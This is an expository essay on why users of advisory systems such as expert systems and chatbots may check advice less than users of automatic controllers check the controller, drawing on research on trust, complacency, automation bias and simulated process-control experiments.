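# Trust in expert advice and trust in automatic control: why users of advisory systems may check less

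## Advisory systems, automatic controllers and the terms of the comparison

An advisory system is a computer system that gives a person a diagnosis, recommendation or answer and leaves the person to act. An automatic controller does the work itself while a person watches and takes over if something goes wrong. Both can fail, and in both cases a person has a chance to prevent the consequences. Psychologists and engineers have therefore studied how far people trust these machines and how closely they watch them. Much of the early research used controllers in simulated industrial plants, and later writers have often applied its findings to advisory systems.

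Process control means keeping a continuous physical process within set limits. In a plant that heats a liquid by pumping it through a line of pipes and valves, for example, a controller measures the flow, compares it with a target and speeds up or slows down the pump. The operator watches the controller and decides when to switch to manual, which is called supervisory control. The plant also has an advisory system. When the flow drops and a faster pump does not restore it, this system takes in readings from around the plant and displays a message that valve 3 has stuck shut. It cannot move the valve, so the operator has to decide whether to believe the message, and then whether to drain the line and have a technician replace the valve.

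### Expert systems and chatbots

The valve adviser is an expert system, a kind of program typical of the 1970s to 1990s that reasoned from rules or other knowledge its builders had taken from human specialists. A rule for the plant might be that if the pump is fast and almost nothing flows beyond valve 3, then valve 3 has probably stuck shut. MYCIN, a Stanford University program of the 1970s, used several hundred rules about bacterial infections to recommend antibiotics.

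In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods described a typical consultation with such a "machine expert". The user starts a session, and the program controls data gathering by requesting facts from the user. It then offers a solution, often a list of possibilities with their likelihoods. The user may ask for an explanation, which usually justifies the solution already given, and finally accepts or overrides the solution. Woods, who worked at the research centre of the engineering company Westinghouse, thought this arrangement reversed the proper priorities, because designers had put their effort into the program and left the user to supply its data and filter out its bad solutions.

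Filtering out a program's wrong solutions is the part of the user's role that matters for trust, and designers supported it least. They judged a program by whether its solutions were usually correct, so some wrong ones would reach the user, and Woods observed that researchers knew very little about how well people could spot them. A user might notice that an answer looked odd for that type of problem, or remember that the program tended to go wrong in that situation, but both take some skill. Designers tended to treat a user's reluctance to accept solutions as a problem with the user. One proposal was to let physicians enter the facts they considered important even if the program didn't use them. This might well make physicians more confident that the program had weighed the whole case, without giving them better grounds for thinking so. Woods had also met commercial developers who worried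 that competitors could learn from the rules behind a solution if the program showed them to users.

Woods feared that users would end up in a double bind, responsible for the outcome but able in practice only to accept or reject the program's solution. By contrast, someone who refers a problem to a human specialist generally hands over the responsibility along with the authority. Some users would then reject every solution, and others would accept every one because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious. Woods was describing a hypothetical program and left readers to judge how well it fitted the products of 1985, so his account is more useful as an analysis of roles than as evidence about behaviour. He did point to reports of the same bind among users of simpler decision aids. He also pointed to reports of it among operators of automated plants whose designers had neglected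 the operator's new job as supervisor, so this problem, at least, is not unique to advisory systems.

Today's chatbots use a different technology but put their users in a similar position. A chatbot generates its answers with a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text, and nobody writes down its knowledge rule by rule. Someone who asks it about a stuck valve still gets an answer that is often right and sometimes wrong, and still has to decide whether to act on it. But the user leads the conversation, and can add facts, object or ask for alternatives. That may be an improvement. Woods cites studies of human advisers by Alty and Coombs, in which the unsatisfactory meetings were the ones where the advisers kept control, asked for particular facts and gave a solution with little explanation of how they had reached it. However, a chatbot user can also ask one question and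 accept the first answer.

Two other differences make a chatbot's advice harder to filter than an expert system's. An expert system on infections had no rules about valves, but a chatbot writes fluently about both, and its prose gives little sign of where its competence ends. An expert system could also print the rules that led to its conclusion, whereas a chatbot's explanation is more generated text, which may not match the computation behind the answer. When a chatbot operates other software, as some can, the person is supervising it rather than taking advice, which is much closer to the case of the pump controller.

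### Four kinds of automation

"Adviser" and "controller" are rough labels. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation more finely, into four kinds of work that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out an action. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so a machine may be highly automated in one and hardly at all in another.

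| Kind of automation | Pump controller | Valve adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Reads the flow sensor | Reads plant sensors, or has the operator type in the readings |
| Analysing information | Compares the flow with the target | Works out which fault would produce these readings |
| Selecting a decision | Computes a new pump speed | May recommend replacing valve 3 |
| Carrying out an action | Changes the pump speed | Nothing: the operator acts |

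The clear difference is in the bottom row. The row above it is less clear-cut. If a system reports that valve 3 has stuck shut, it is giving a diagnosis, which is analysis, and the operator still has to choose what to do. If it says to replace valve 3, it has also selected the action. Both are advice in the ordinary sense, but the second leaves the operator less to work out, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

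Research on trust in automation mostly uses a broader category. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define automation as any technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This definition covers both the pump controller and the valve adviser. Its breadth is convenient for a review, but it also makes it easy to apply findings about one kind of machine to the other without checking whether they still hold.

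### Trust, reliance, agreement and checking

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. For example, an operator trusts an adviser if they expect it to identify a fault correctly, knowing that a mistake would mean hours of lost production. Trust in this sense requires uncertainty. *Credibility and Computing Technology*, a review of research on when people believe computers, gives the pocket calculator as a case where credibility is not an issue, because users do not recognise that it could be biased or incompetent.

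Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving the system in control. The operator relies on the controller by leaving the pump on automatic, and relies on the adviser by ordering a new valve 3 because the message named it. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit, which they often do not. For example, an operator may trust the controller but still run the pump by hand because engaging the automatic mode takes more effort than it saves.

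An operator agrees with an advisory system when they reach the same conclusion as the system. If the system advises that valve 3 has stuck shut, an operator who also thinks so agrees with it, regardless of how they came to that conclusion.

Checking a system's output means gathering or examining evidence, other than the system's own claims, that could show the output is wrong. An operator told that valve 3 is blocking the line can check by reading the pressure on both sides of the valve. High pressure before the valve and almost none after it is consistent with the diagnosis, but equal pressure on both sides means something else is blocking the line. Asking the adviser to repeat its conclusion or reading its explanation does not count as checking, though the explanation may tell the operator which gauge to read. Checks also differ in which errors they can reveal. If the adviser drew its conclusion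 from those same two gauges, reading them could expose a bad inference but not a broken gauge, which only a technician at the valve could find.

These four can occur in almost any combination. Suppose an adviser recommends a replacement to two operators on different shifts who distrust it equally. The first reads the gauges, finds the expected drop in pressure, and orders the replacement. The second has three alarms sounding and a manager who expects staff to follow the system, and orders the replacement without looking at the gauges. A maintenance log would show the same action on both nights, even though only the first operator checked the advice.

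Woods mentions a way of modelling the user as a filter, which expresses the same point more exactly. The model uses two quantities from signal detection theory, the mathematical study of how observers tell a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well the user can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The response criterion is how much evidence the user needs before accepting or rejecting a solution, given the consequences of each kind of mistake. If the plant relabels its adviser an "expert" and operators begin to accept more of its wrong diagnoses, they may be reading as many gauges as before but accepting diagnoses on weaker evidence, which is a shift in the criterion. Or they may be reading fewer gauges, which lowers their sensitivity. Checking has declined only in the second case, and a count of accepted diagnoses would not distinguish the two.

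### Perceived expertise and calibration

Perceived expertise is how competent the user believes the system to be in the matter at hand, regardless of its actual accuracy. *Credibility and Computing Technology* treats it as one of two main parts of credibility. The other is trustworthiness in a narrow sense, the impression that a source is truthful, unbiased and well-intentioned. An operator could think the valve adviser is highly competent but still suspect that its manufacturer, which also sells valves, tuned it to recommend replacements.

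The same review distinguishes several sources of belief in a system's competence. The operator may presume that computers are good at this sort of task, have heard the system praised, like the look of its screen, or have watched it diagnose forty faults correctly. The forty correct diagnoses are evidence of accuracy, but the look of the screen is hardly evidence at all. Praise is only as good as its basis, so praise based on an independent test is much stronger evidence than a salesman's description. The review found no solid evidence that people regard computers as more credible than human experts, and some studies suggested they regard them as less credible. Any study of perceived expertise therefore has to measure it or induce it rather than assume it.

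Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capability. Lee and See trace the idea in part to Bonnie Muir, whose work in the 1980s began much of the research on trust in controllers. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. If an adviser is good at finding stuck valves but poor at finding faulty sensors, an operator with one general level of trust in it will trust it too much or too little on at least one of those tasks.

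Complacency is monitoring or checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. One of Lee and See's examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Automation bias is using a system's output in place of one's own search for evidence. It leads to two kinds of mistake. An operator may follow wrong advice and replace valve 3 when the fault is a clogged filter, or may overlook a leaking seal because the adviser displayed no message about it.

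Researchers usually treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed both and proposed a single model based on attention. According to the review, complacency occurs when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, so an operator with three alarms sounding is more likely to become complacent than one who only has to watch a pump.

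### Two claims, and the cost of a check

Discussions of trust in machines often treat two claims as one, though either could be true without the other. The first is that people check an advisory system's output less when they see the system as an expert. To support this claim, a study has to measure checking directly, because trust ratings and agreement rates can both rise while checking stays the same. It also has to hold the system's actual accuracy constant, because people may check less when there are fewer errors to find. The second claim is that trust in advice works differently from trust in automatic control, so findings about operators of automatic pumps may not apply to people who receive a diagnosis.

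Neither claim says that less checking is a mistake. A check costs time and attention, and it is worth making only where errors are likely enough, or costly enough, to repay it. As a rough rule, a check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* the loss that catching it would prevent, and *c* the cost of the check. Suppose reading the gauges takes ten minutes and catches nine wrong diagnoses in ten, and replacing the wrong valve stops the plant for four hours. If the adviser is wrong once in fifty times, a check saves 4.3 minutes on average and costs ten, and an operator who skips it is behaving sensibly. If the adviser is wrong once in ten times, the check saves 21.6 minutes, and skipping it is complacent.

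So a low rate of checking can't establish complacency without some standard for how much checking would have been right. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides one for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automatic. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the way with the lowest penalty. Applied to earlier experimental data, it showed that participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty, which is better evidence of a fault than a count of glances would be. But this result depends on the model, in which the best pattern of sampling is the same however reliable the automation is. Under the rule above, a check becomes less valuable as reliability rises, so the model and the rule could lead to different judgments of the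 same operator.

Operators can act only on the error rate they believe the adviser has. If the word "expert" on the screen leads them to believe that the adviser is wrong once in fifty times when it is actually wrong once in ten, they will skip a check that would have saved more than twice its cost. If the adviser is in fact wrong only once in fifty times, the same word will have saved them some unnecessary trips to the gauges.

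## Theories of why perceived expertise reduces checking

Suppose the plant adds the word "expert" to the valve adviser's screen without changing the program, and operators start reading the gauges less often. At least five explanations are possible. Operators may be judging the adviser by the reputation of experts in general, or they may be thinking less about its messages. They may have decided that they could not judge its answers anyway, or that checking is no longer worth the trouble. Or the word may have started a habit of not checking, which a run of good results then strengthened. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Most of these explanations come from other fields, such as philosophy and research on persuasion, so they may not apply to advisory systems.

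### Trust by category

Lee and See describe three processes by which people come to trust a machine. In the analytic process, the user reasons from evidence about the machine, such as its record on different kinds of fault. In the analogical process, the user judges the machine by its reputation or the category it seems to fit. For example, people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. The affective process consists of feelings such as ease or alarm, which can guide people when no rule applies and they have no attention to spare for reasoning. Lee and See think that feelings influence analysis more than the reverse.

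The label "expert" fits the analogical process. An operator who has never seen the adviser's record can class the adviser as an expert and expect it to perform as experts usually do, which takes much less work than studying the record. In Lee and See's model, trust then affects which information a person selects and how they interpret it, so the label could reduce checking. An operator who already feels sure that valve 3 has stuck may not look at the gauges, or may take an ambiguous reading as support for the diagnosis.

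Two findings in Lee and See's review suggest that words alone can have such effects. In one, people thought a television set provided better content when they saw it as a specialist set, such as one that showed only news. In the other, people responded more slowly to warnings after a series of false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the slowing. The warning study is more relevant here because it measured behaviour, though it measured speed of response rather than checking. Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, asked people to find military targets in radar images with the help of an aid that gave numerical confidence ratings. He concluded that people judged these ratings by analogy, even though they could have analysed the numbers.

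If users rely on the label "expert" in place of a track record, the label should matter most before they have seen the adviser perform. Lee and See report that people's general expectations influence trust most when a situation is ambiguous, and less as a relationship progresses. If two groups of operators worked for months with the same adviser under different names, and the group with the "expert" still checked less by the same margin as on the first day, that would be evidence against this account. Trust based on a category should also be fragile in abnormal conditions, because it rests on how members of the category normally perform.

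### Expertise as a persuasive cue

Petty and Cacioppo's *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986) presents a theory of how messages change people's attitudes. People who are motivated and able to think about a message's content ("elaboration") follow the central route and respond to the quality of the arguments. Others follow the peripheral route and respond to surface features. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* lists the speaker's apparent expertise among these features, along with the number of arguments and the listener's mood.

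In the original experimental method, as demonstrated in a video by the science publisher JoVE, participants believe they are rating the sound quality of recorded arguments. The researchers vary the issue's personal relevance, the arguments' content and the source's expertise. In the version that Petty, Cacioppo and a colleague published in 1981, participants heard a proposal for a new exam that students would have to pass to graduate. The quality of the arguments made more difference to students who expected to take the exam, while the source's expertise made more difference to those who did not.

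An operator near the end of a shift might treat the valve adviser in the same way, accepting its diagnosis because the system is labelled an expert, without following the reasons given in the message. The label should therefore have the most effect on people who are distracted, know little about valves or have little at stake. It should have little effect on an alert technician who will have to drain the line if the diagnosis is wrong. The theory would fail here if the technician relied on the label as much as the others did.

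This theory does not directly address checking, however. The students could only think about the arguments they heard, and an operator could likewise study the adviser's explanation closely without ever looking at a gauge. People who pay little attention to a message may plausibly also be reluctant to seek outside evidence, but persuasion experiments do not establish this. Jaap Dijkstra nevertheless used the theory to explain why people agree with wrong advice from expert systems.

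Petty and Cacioppo's theory also allows the same feature to work as a cue, an argument or a reason to think harder, so an impressive source might make an undecided listener pay more attention. The theory could therefore fit either more checking or less, unless the researcher says in advance how motivated and able the users are.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the division into two routes and treat a source's expertise as evidence like any other. The listener reasons that experts are usually right and this source is an expert, so the claim is probably right. They suggest that expertise looked like a shortcut for unmotivated listeners because experimenters presented it in a few simple words and made the arguments long. If so, operators who rely on the label are not necessarily failing to think. It would also follow that, if the plant replaced the word "expert" with ten pages of test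 results, the adviser's expertise would have the most influence on the most motivated operators.

### Deferring to a better-informed adviser

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that deferring to experts is often the most rational thing a layperson can do. Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reason to believe that A has carried out the inquiry needed to get that evidence. Hardwig thinks B then has good reason to believe the claim, even if B could not carry out the inquiry, assess its results or perhaps even understand them. He gives the example of his own belief in relativity, which he holds despite having struggled with first-year calculus. If such beliefs were irrational, he points out, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could verify a smaller share of what was known.

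Hardwig argues that a layperson who insists on settling a technical question alone will usually reach a cruder answer than the expert's, so it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. The layperson may raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is a good one. He says that even a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the problem and then make their own diagnosis.

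The philosopher Thomas Grundmann has defended a similar position, the "preemption view". On this view, once we learn what an authority believes, we "should not make any more use of our own reasoning" as evidence on the question. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023), which quotes Grundmann, objects that this framing fits too easily with the idea of a natural hierarchy of intelligence. A milder position is that an expert's word deserves a lot of weight but does not cancel all other evidence. The difference matters less for an operator, because a pressure reading is a new fact about the plant that the adviser may not have had, so even an operator who distrusts their own theories about valves could have a good reason to look at the gauge.

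Hardwig recognises several limits to deference. An expert may have an interest in the outcome, lie, or refuse to admit a mistake. Experts may disagree, in which case the layperson should suspend belief if possible. Sometimes the layperson cannot find out who the experts are, and can expose only the more obvious frauds by asking questions. This last limit is serious for advisory systems, since the word "expert" on a screen is a claim to expertise that may be false. Hardwig's argument supports deference to a source that the user has good reason to consider expert, and the label alone is not a good reason.

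Hardwig was writing about what people ought to believe. His argument explains behaviour only if people also notice when they cannot judge an answer and defer for that reason. The label should then have a large effect on a trainee and little effect on a technician who has repaired these valves for twenty years. If it reduced the number of gauge readings equally for both, dependence could not be the explanation.

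Dependence might also change the kind of check people make. Hardwig's layperson can ask other experts about the first expert or get a second opinion. Similarly, a trainee who phones the technician for an independent view of valve 3 is checking, because that view is evidence from outside the adviser. A study that counted only gauge readings would record the call as a failure to check.

People who can't verify advice still react to errors they can see. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 participants planned a course schedule with a human adviser. In some conditions the adviser failed to notice an invalid course, and the adviser or an AI system then corrected the schedule. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, but those who had seen an error trusted the adviser less. Making the correction did not increase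 trust in the AI system. The experiment measured trust and willingness to use the adviser again, so it doesn't show whether participants would have checked more if they could.

### Saving effort

A simpler possibility is that people check when they expect a check to be worth its cost. The rule for when a check pays becomes a theory of behaviour if every quantity in it is the user's own estimate. Let *p* now stand for the believed chance that the advice is right rather than wrong. The user checks when

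*c* < (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L*

where *c*, *d* and *L* are still the cost of the check, its chance of exposing an error and the loss from a wrong decision. The following numbers are only illustrative, with *c* and *L* in the same units.

| Case | *p* | *d* | *L* | Expected benefit | *c* | Does the user check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.90 | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| The label raises confidence in the adviser | 0.97 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.5 | 3 | No |
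| The label lowers confidence in one's own judgment | 0.90 | 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 3 | No |

So a label can stop users from checking by raising *p* or by lowering *d*. Trust by category and persuasion would both raise *p*. Dependence would lower *d*, because users who think the matter is beyond them see little chance of finding a mistake. With the other numbers as in the first row, the user stops checking once *p* passes 0.94 or *d* falls below 0.3. A modest change in belief can therefore stop a user from checking altogether. In a group whose costs and beliefs vary, the same change would look like a gradual decline in checking.

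An observer who sees only that operators have stopped checking cannot tell which belief changed, but the two cases need different remedies. If the label has raised *p* too far, the plant can publish the adviser's real error rate. If the label has lowered *d*, publishing an error rate of one in ten will not help much, because the operators already believe that figure. They need training in reading the gauges, or gauges that are easier to read.

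The most distinctive prediction of this account is that users will start checking again if the stakes are high enough or checking takes little enough effort. In the second row, this should happen if the loss from a wrong decision exceeds 200 or the effort of a check falls below 1.5. In the third row, the thresholds are 150 and 2. Saving effort would be a poor explanation if operators who skipped a ten-minute inspection also skipped a one-second glance at a gauge when a long shutdown was at stake.

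The account is hard to refute, since some combination of *p*, *d* and *c* will fit almost any amount of checking. A good test has to measure the beliefs separately, or change the costs and see whether checking changes too. The account does not require people to do arithmetic. A rough feeling that a check is "not worth it" is enough, provided it responds to the same quantities.

### When second-guessing makes decisions worse

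The formula treats effort as the only drawback of checking, but users who check advice sometimes reject correct advice. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) includes this risk in a simple probability model. The paper dates from the late 1980s, the era of expert systems, and went online in 2013.

In their main example, the aid is right 70% of the time and the user, working alone, is right 60% of the time. The user considers each recommendation and accepts half of them. After a rejection there is less time to solve the problem, so the user's accuracy falls to 40%. If the user is no more likely to accept good advice than bad, the share of correct decisions is

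0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

This is worse than always accepting the advice, which gives 0.70, or even ignoring the aid, which gives 0.60. The user has spent time deliberating without separating good advice from bad.

The result improves if the user has some ability to tell them apart. Let *a* be the chance that the user judges a recommendation correctly, accepting it if it is right and rejecting it if it is wrong. A correct decision can then come about in three ways: the user accepts right advice, rejects right advice but finds the answer anyway, or rejects wrong advice and finds the answer. Adding these up gives

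0.7*a* + 0.7(1 − *a*) × 0.4 + 0.3*a* × 0.4 = 0.28 + 0.54*a*

When *a* is 0.7, Lehner and colleagues get 0.66, so considering the advice now beats working alone but still does not beat accepting it automatically. By the same equation, *a* must exceed about 0.59 for the aid to be worth considering, and about 0.78 for case-by-case judgment to be better than accepting everything.

A user who knows their own limits can also gain from an aid without having to find errors in its answers. In another of the paper's examples, the user decides beforehand whether to solve a problem alone or hand it to the aid, and predicts their own success correctly 70% of the time. If the aid's successes are independent of the user's and the decision takes no time, the combined accuracy is about 74%.

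The overlap between the user's and the aid's abilities also matters. Lehner and colleagues consider a user who solves only problems that the aid also solves, which might happen when designers copy the methods of human experts. Rejecting wrong advice then achieves nothing, because the user will get those problems wrong too. If *a* is still 0.7 and the user's accuracy after a rejection still averages 40%, the share of correct decisions falls from 0.66 to 0.61. Lehner and colleagues report 0.67 for their version of this case, but they assume the user keeps the full 60% accuracy after rejecting advice.

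The model is a good argument against second-guessing on instinct but a weaker one against checking, because a check can help users tell correct advice from incorrect when they otherwise could not. An operator who only considers whether a stuck valve sounds plausible may have an *a* near 0.5, while one who reads the pressure on both sides of the valve may do far better. In the example, the user also knows that the aid is more accurate than they are, but a label does not establish this. If the aid were right only half the time, accepting everything would be worse than ignoring it.

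According to Lehner and colleagues, users need to know where an aid tends to fail. An earlier experiment by Lehner and Zirk found that even a basic understanding of how an expert system worked could greatly improve performance. Developers, however, have little reason to advertise a product's weaknesses. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley tested people with aids that were right 93% of the time and compared their results with seven statistical models. They started from the premise that people with such an aid often do worse than an ideal combination of their own judgment and the aid's would allow. It would therefore be unwise to assume that users check the right amount, whether they check a lot or a little.

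### Learned carelessness

All these accounts could apply to a user's first encounter with an adviser, but learned carelessness develops over many encounters. A user skips a check, the advice turns out well, and the user has saved some effort with no apparent harm. This rewards the omission and makes the user more likely to skip later checks. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes this as a self-amplifying loop and pairs it with an opposing loop, in which a failure of the aid reduces trust and makes users careful again.

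A run of correct advice may be mostly luck. If an adviser is wrong one time in ten and its errors are independent, it still has a 59% chance of getting five cases in a row right, and a 12% chance of getting twenty in a row right. Users who skip checks may also miss some of its errors, which makes its record look better than it is. A label could persuade the user to skip the first few checks. After that, the habit of not checking would sustain itself, and removing the label might not make the user start checking again.

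Reichenbach and colleagues tested the loops with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. An aid diagnosed each fault and carried out the repair once the participant confirmed the diagnosis. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs to see their readings for ten seconds. They had learned to diagnose the faults without help, and the experimenters had warned them that the aid was imperfect and told them to always check its diagnoses. The aid gave some participants five correct diagnoses, and others twenty, before a wrong one at the end of the session. In half of the groups, it had also made an error at the beginning.

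Roughly as the theory predicts, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks among participants who received twenty correct diagnoses in a row, and fell sharply after the aid failed. But these participants' checking did not decline significantly from block to block. Participants who had not seen an early failure looked at an average of 92.0% of the necessary readings, compared with 97.4% for those who had. A longer run of correct diagnoses also did not make people more likely to accept the wrong one at the end. Six of the 44 participants with the short run accepted it, as did five of the 44 with the long run.

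The early failure made a clearer difference. Only 2 of the 44 participants who had experienced one accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. So the experiment supports the loop in which failures make people careful, but gives little support to the loop in which successes make them careless. It was not a very favourable test for carelessness, though, because a check took a few clicks, the warning was explicit, and the session lasted about two hours at most, which is too short to develop a habit that takes weeks to form in a real plant.

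Carelessness may also take a form that click records cannot show. Of the 11 participants who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. When the experimenters questioned them straight afterwards, 4 of these 5 could not correctly recall what they had seen. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". These people kept opening the readings but seem to have stopped paying attention to them.

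### High expectations and visible errors

An expert label could also have the opposite effect. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people hold a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that automation will not make errors. As Spain explains it, this expectation makes errors easy to remember, so people underestimate the machine's reliability and stop using it, even when it would outperform them. The idea is part of a broader theory that people compare the machine's perceived reliability with their own and rely on whichever seems more reliable.

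Lee and See support it by citing the same researchers' finding that people were more likely to reject help from an automated aid than from a human one, even though they said they preferred the automated aid. Later evidence is mixed. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues say that more recent research has contradicted the schema, and they designed an experiment to resolve the conflict by describing the same kind of support as coming from an AI system, an expert or a novice.

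The schema concerns automation in general, so applying it to a label such as "expert" requires a further assumption. If the label raises expectations, the adviser's first obvious mistake should surprise users more, and their trust should fall faster than it would with a modestly described adviser. The schema and the other accounts all allow high trust and little checking before any mistake, and differ only on what happens afterwards.

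Mistakes damage an expert's reputation only if people notice them. An operator who is told that valve 3 is faulty, drains the line and finds the valve working knows that the diagnosis was wrong. But a trainee who cannot judge a wrong diagnosis may never find out, particularly if the plant recovers for some other reason. People who check less can therefore miss errors that would have damaged the expert's reputation, and an experiment that tells participants about every mistake will exaggerate how quickly that reputation collapses.

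### Observations that would separate the accounts

The accounts overlap, and more than one could be true of the same person. A useful experiment would give people identical advice under different labels, record their checks, and then change one condition at a time. The table shows, for each account, what to expect if it were the whole explanation.

| Account | A wrong decision becomes more costly | Users learn how to judge the advice | A check becomes almost free |
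|---|---|---|---|
| Trust by category | Little change | Little change until users have seen a record | Little change |
| Shallow processing | Label matters less | Label matters less | Little change |
| Dependence | More second opinions, but few other checks | Label stops mattering | Little change, since users cannot interpret the result |
| Saving effort | Checking returns | Checking returns if *d* rises enough | Checking returns |
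| Learned carelessness | Little change while results stay good | Little change while results stay good | The habit weakens slowly |

Experimenters could distinguish shallow processing from saving effort by making the check almost effortless. Users who are saving effort should respond at once, whereas users who have not thought about the message have no particular reason to respond to an easier check. Raising the stakes would not separate the two explanations, because users should take more care under either. To distinguish dependence from trust by category, experimenters could ask participants how often they expect the adviser to be right and how likely they would be to spot a mistake. These questions might themselves encourage checking, so it would be better to ask them of a separate group that sees the same label.

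Timing can also help distinguish trust by category from carelessness. If people check less because they trust the category, the difference in checking between labels should be largest at the start and shrink as both groups see the same record. If they are becoming careless, checking should decline as good results accumulate, even among people who never saw the word "expert".

Researchers can then test the perfect-automation schema by comparing trust in the "expert" after a visible error with trust in an unlabelled adviser that has the same record. If people treat the label as evidence of accuracy, one mistake should weaken that evidence without reversing it, so they should still trust the "expert" at least as much as the unlabelled adviser. If they expected perfection, they may trust the "expert" less than the unlabelled adviser and check it more. A faster fall in trust in the "expert" is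 not enough to support the schema, because trust by category can also collapse, and trust in the "expert" starts higher.

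## Process-control simulations: what makes operators trust and monitor a controller

Bonnie Muir's 1987 paper *Trust between humans and machines, and the design of decision aids* was about systems that give advice. She wanted designers to help users trust such a system as much as it deserved. Her experiments, however, used a simulated milk plant in which a student chose when to run a pump by hand and when to leave it to an automatic controller. Several later researchers used similar simulated plants, so much of the evidence for a theory first developed for advisory systems comes from studies of controllers.

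### Muir's theory

Muir assumed that trust in a machine would resemble trust in a person, and combined two accounts of trust between people. One, by the sociologist Bernard Barber, divides trust into three expectations. The most general is persistence, the expectation that the natural and moral order will continue. Competence is the expectation that others can do their jobs, as when a patient expects a surgeon to operate well. Fiduciary responsibility is the expectation that people with a duty to us will put our interests before their own.

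The psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna studied how trust grows in close relationships. They thought it rests first on how predictably a partner acts, then, with more experience, on whether the partner's character seems dependable, and finally on faith, which is confidence about situations in which the partner's past conduct is no guide.

Muir crossed the two lists to make a grid, as Jieun Lee (2020) explains in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Tsukuba. The table adapts two of the grid's rows to a pump controller. The row for persistence adds little here, because pump operators don't doubt the laws of physics.

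| Expectation | Predictability of acts | Dependability of character | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | The pump has delivered the right flow each time | It is a good pump | It will deliver the right flow in conditions it has not yet met |
| Responsibility | The pump has kept the vat at a safe level each time | Its makers built it to protect the plant | It will go on protecting the plant, whatever happens |

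Muir predicted that trust in machines would develop in the same order as trust in people. A new operator could judge the pump only by how it behaved. The operator would later form an opinion of the pump as a whole, and only then trust it in untested conditions.

### The pasteurisation experiments

Muir tested the theory with Neville Moray in two experiments, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996). In their simulated plant, raw milk flows from a vat through a heater. Jieun Lee later rebuilt the plant and describes in detail how it works. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised. Cooler milk goes back to the vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator controls the heating by hand but can either type in a pump speed or switch the pump to automatic. The aim is to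 pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the vat run empty.

The pump's actual flow and displayed flow could each be correct, wrong by a constant amount or wrong by a varying amount, which gave nine versions of the plant. In Jieun Lee's reconstruction, a constant error made the value 10% too high, and a variable error was random with a standard deviation of 2% of the target flow. Operators ran every version and rated the pump after each run for overall trust and for qualities such as competence and predictability. Jieun Lee lists the original participants as six male engineering students, who first trained for at least seven sessions.

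Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent the operator thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's output. For example, a display that reads too high does no harm if the operator can judge the flow from the level in the vat, but it may make the operator wonder what else is wrong with the pump.

This reaction may be reasonable, because a harmless error can be a sign of poor workmanship elsewhere. Operators who distrusted one function of a component also trusted its other function less, but they did not extend their distrust to an independent component or to other plants. Two functions of the same pump are more likely to fail together than two separate machines are, so the operators seem to have generalised about as far as the evidence justified.

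Operators who trusted the automation used it more and monitored it less, but overall use was low. According to Jieun Lee's comparison, the pump was on automatic for only 11.67% of the time on average, and operators still pasteurised 97.3% of the milk. The strong correlation between trust and use therefore came from people who did most of the work successfully by hand.

The predicted order of development was wrong. Muir and Moray examined which of the three ratings best predicted overall trust as operators gained experience. At first it was faith, then dependability, and finally predictability. The new operators who trusted the pump were therefore mainly those who expected it to cope with future conditions, and their ratings of its predictability were a poorer guide to their trust. This doesn't mean that new operators had a great deal of faith in the pump.

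### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See resolve the conflict by distinguishing three kinds of information that can support trust. Performance is what the automation does, including its record of reliability. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. These correspond roughly to predictability, dependability and faith, but people can acquire the three kinds of information in any order.

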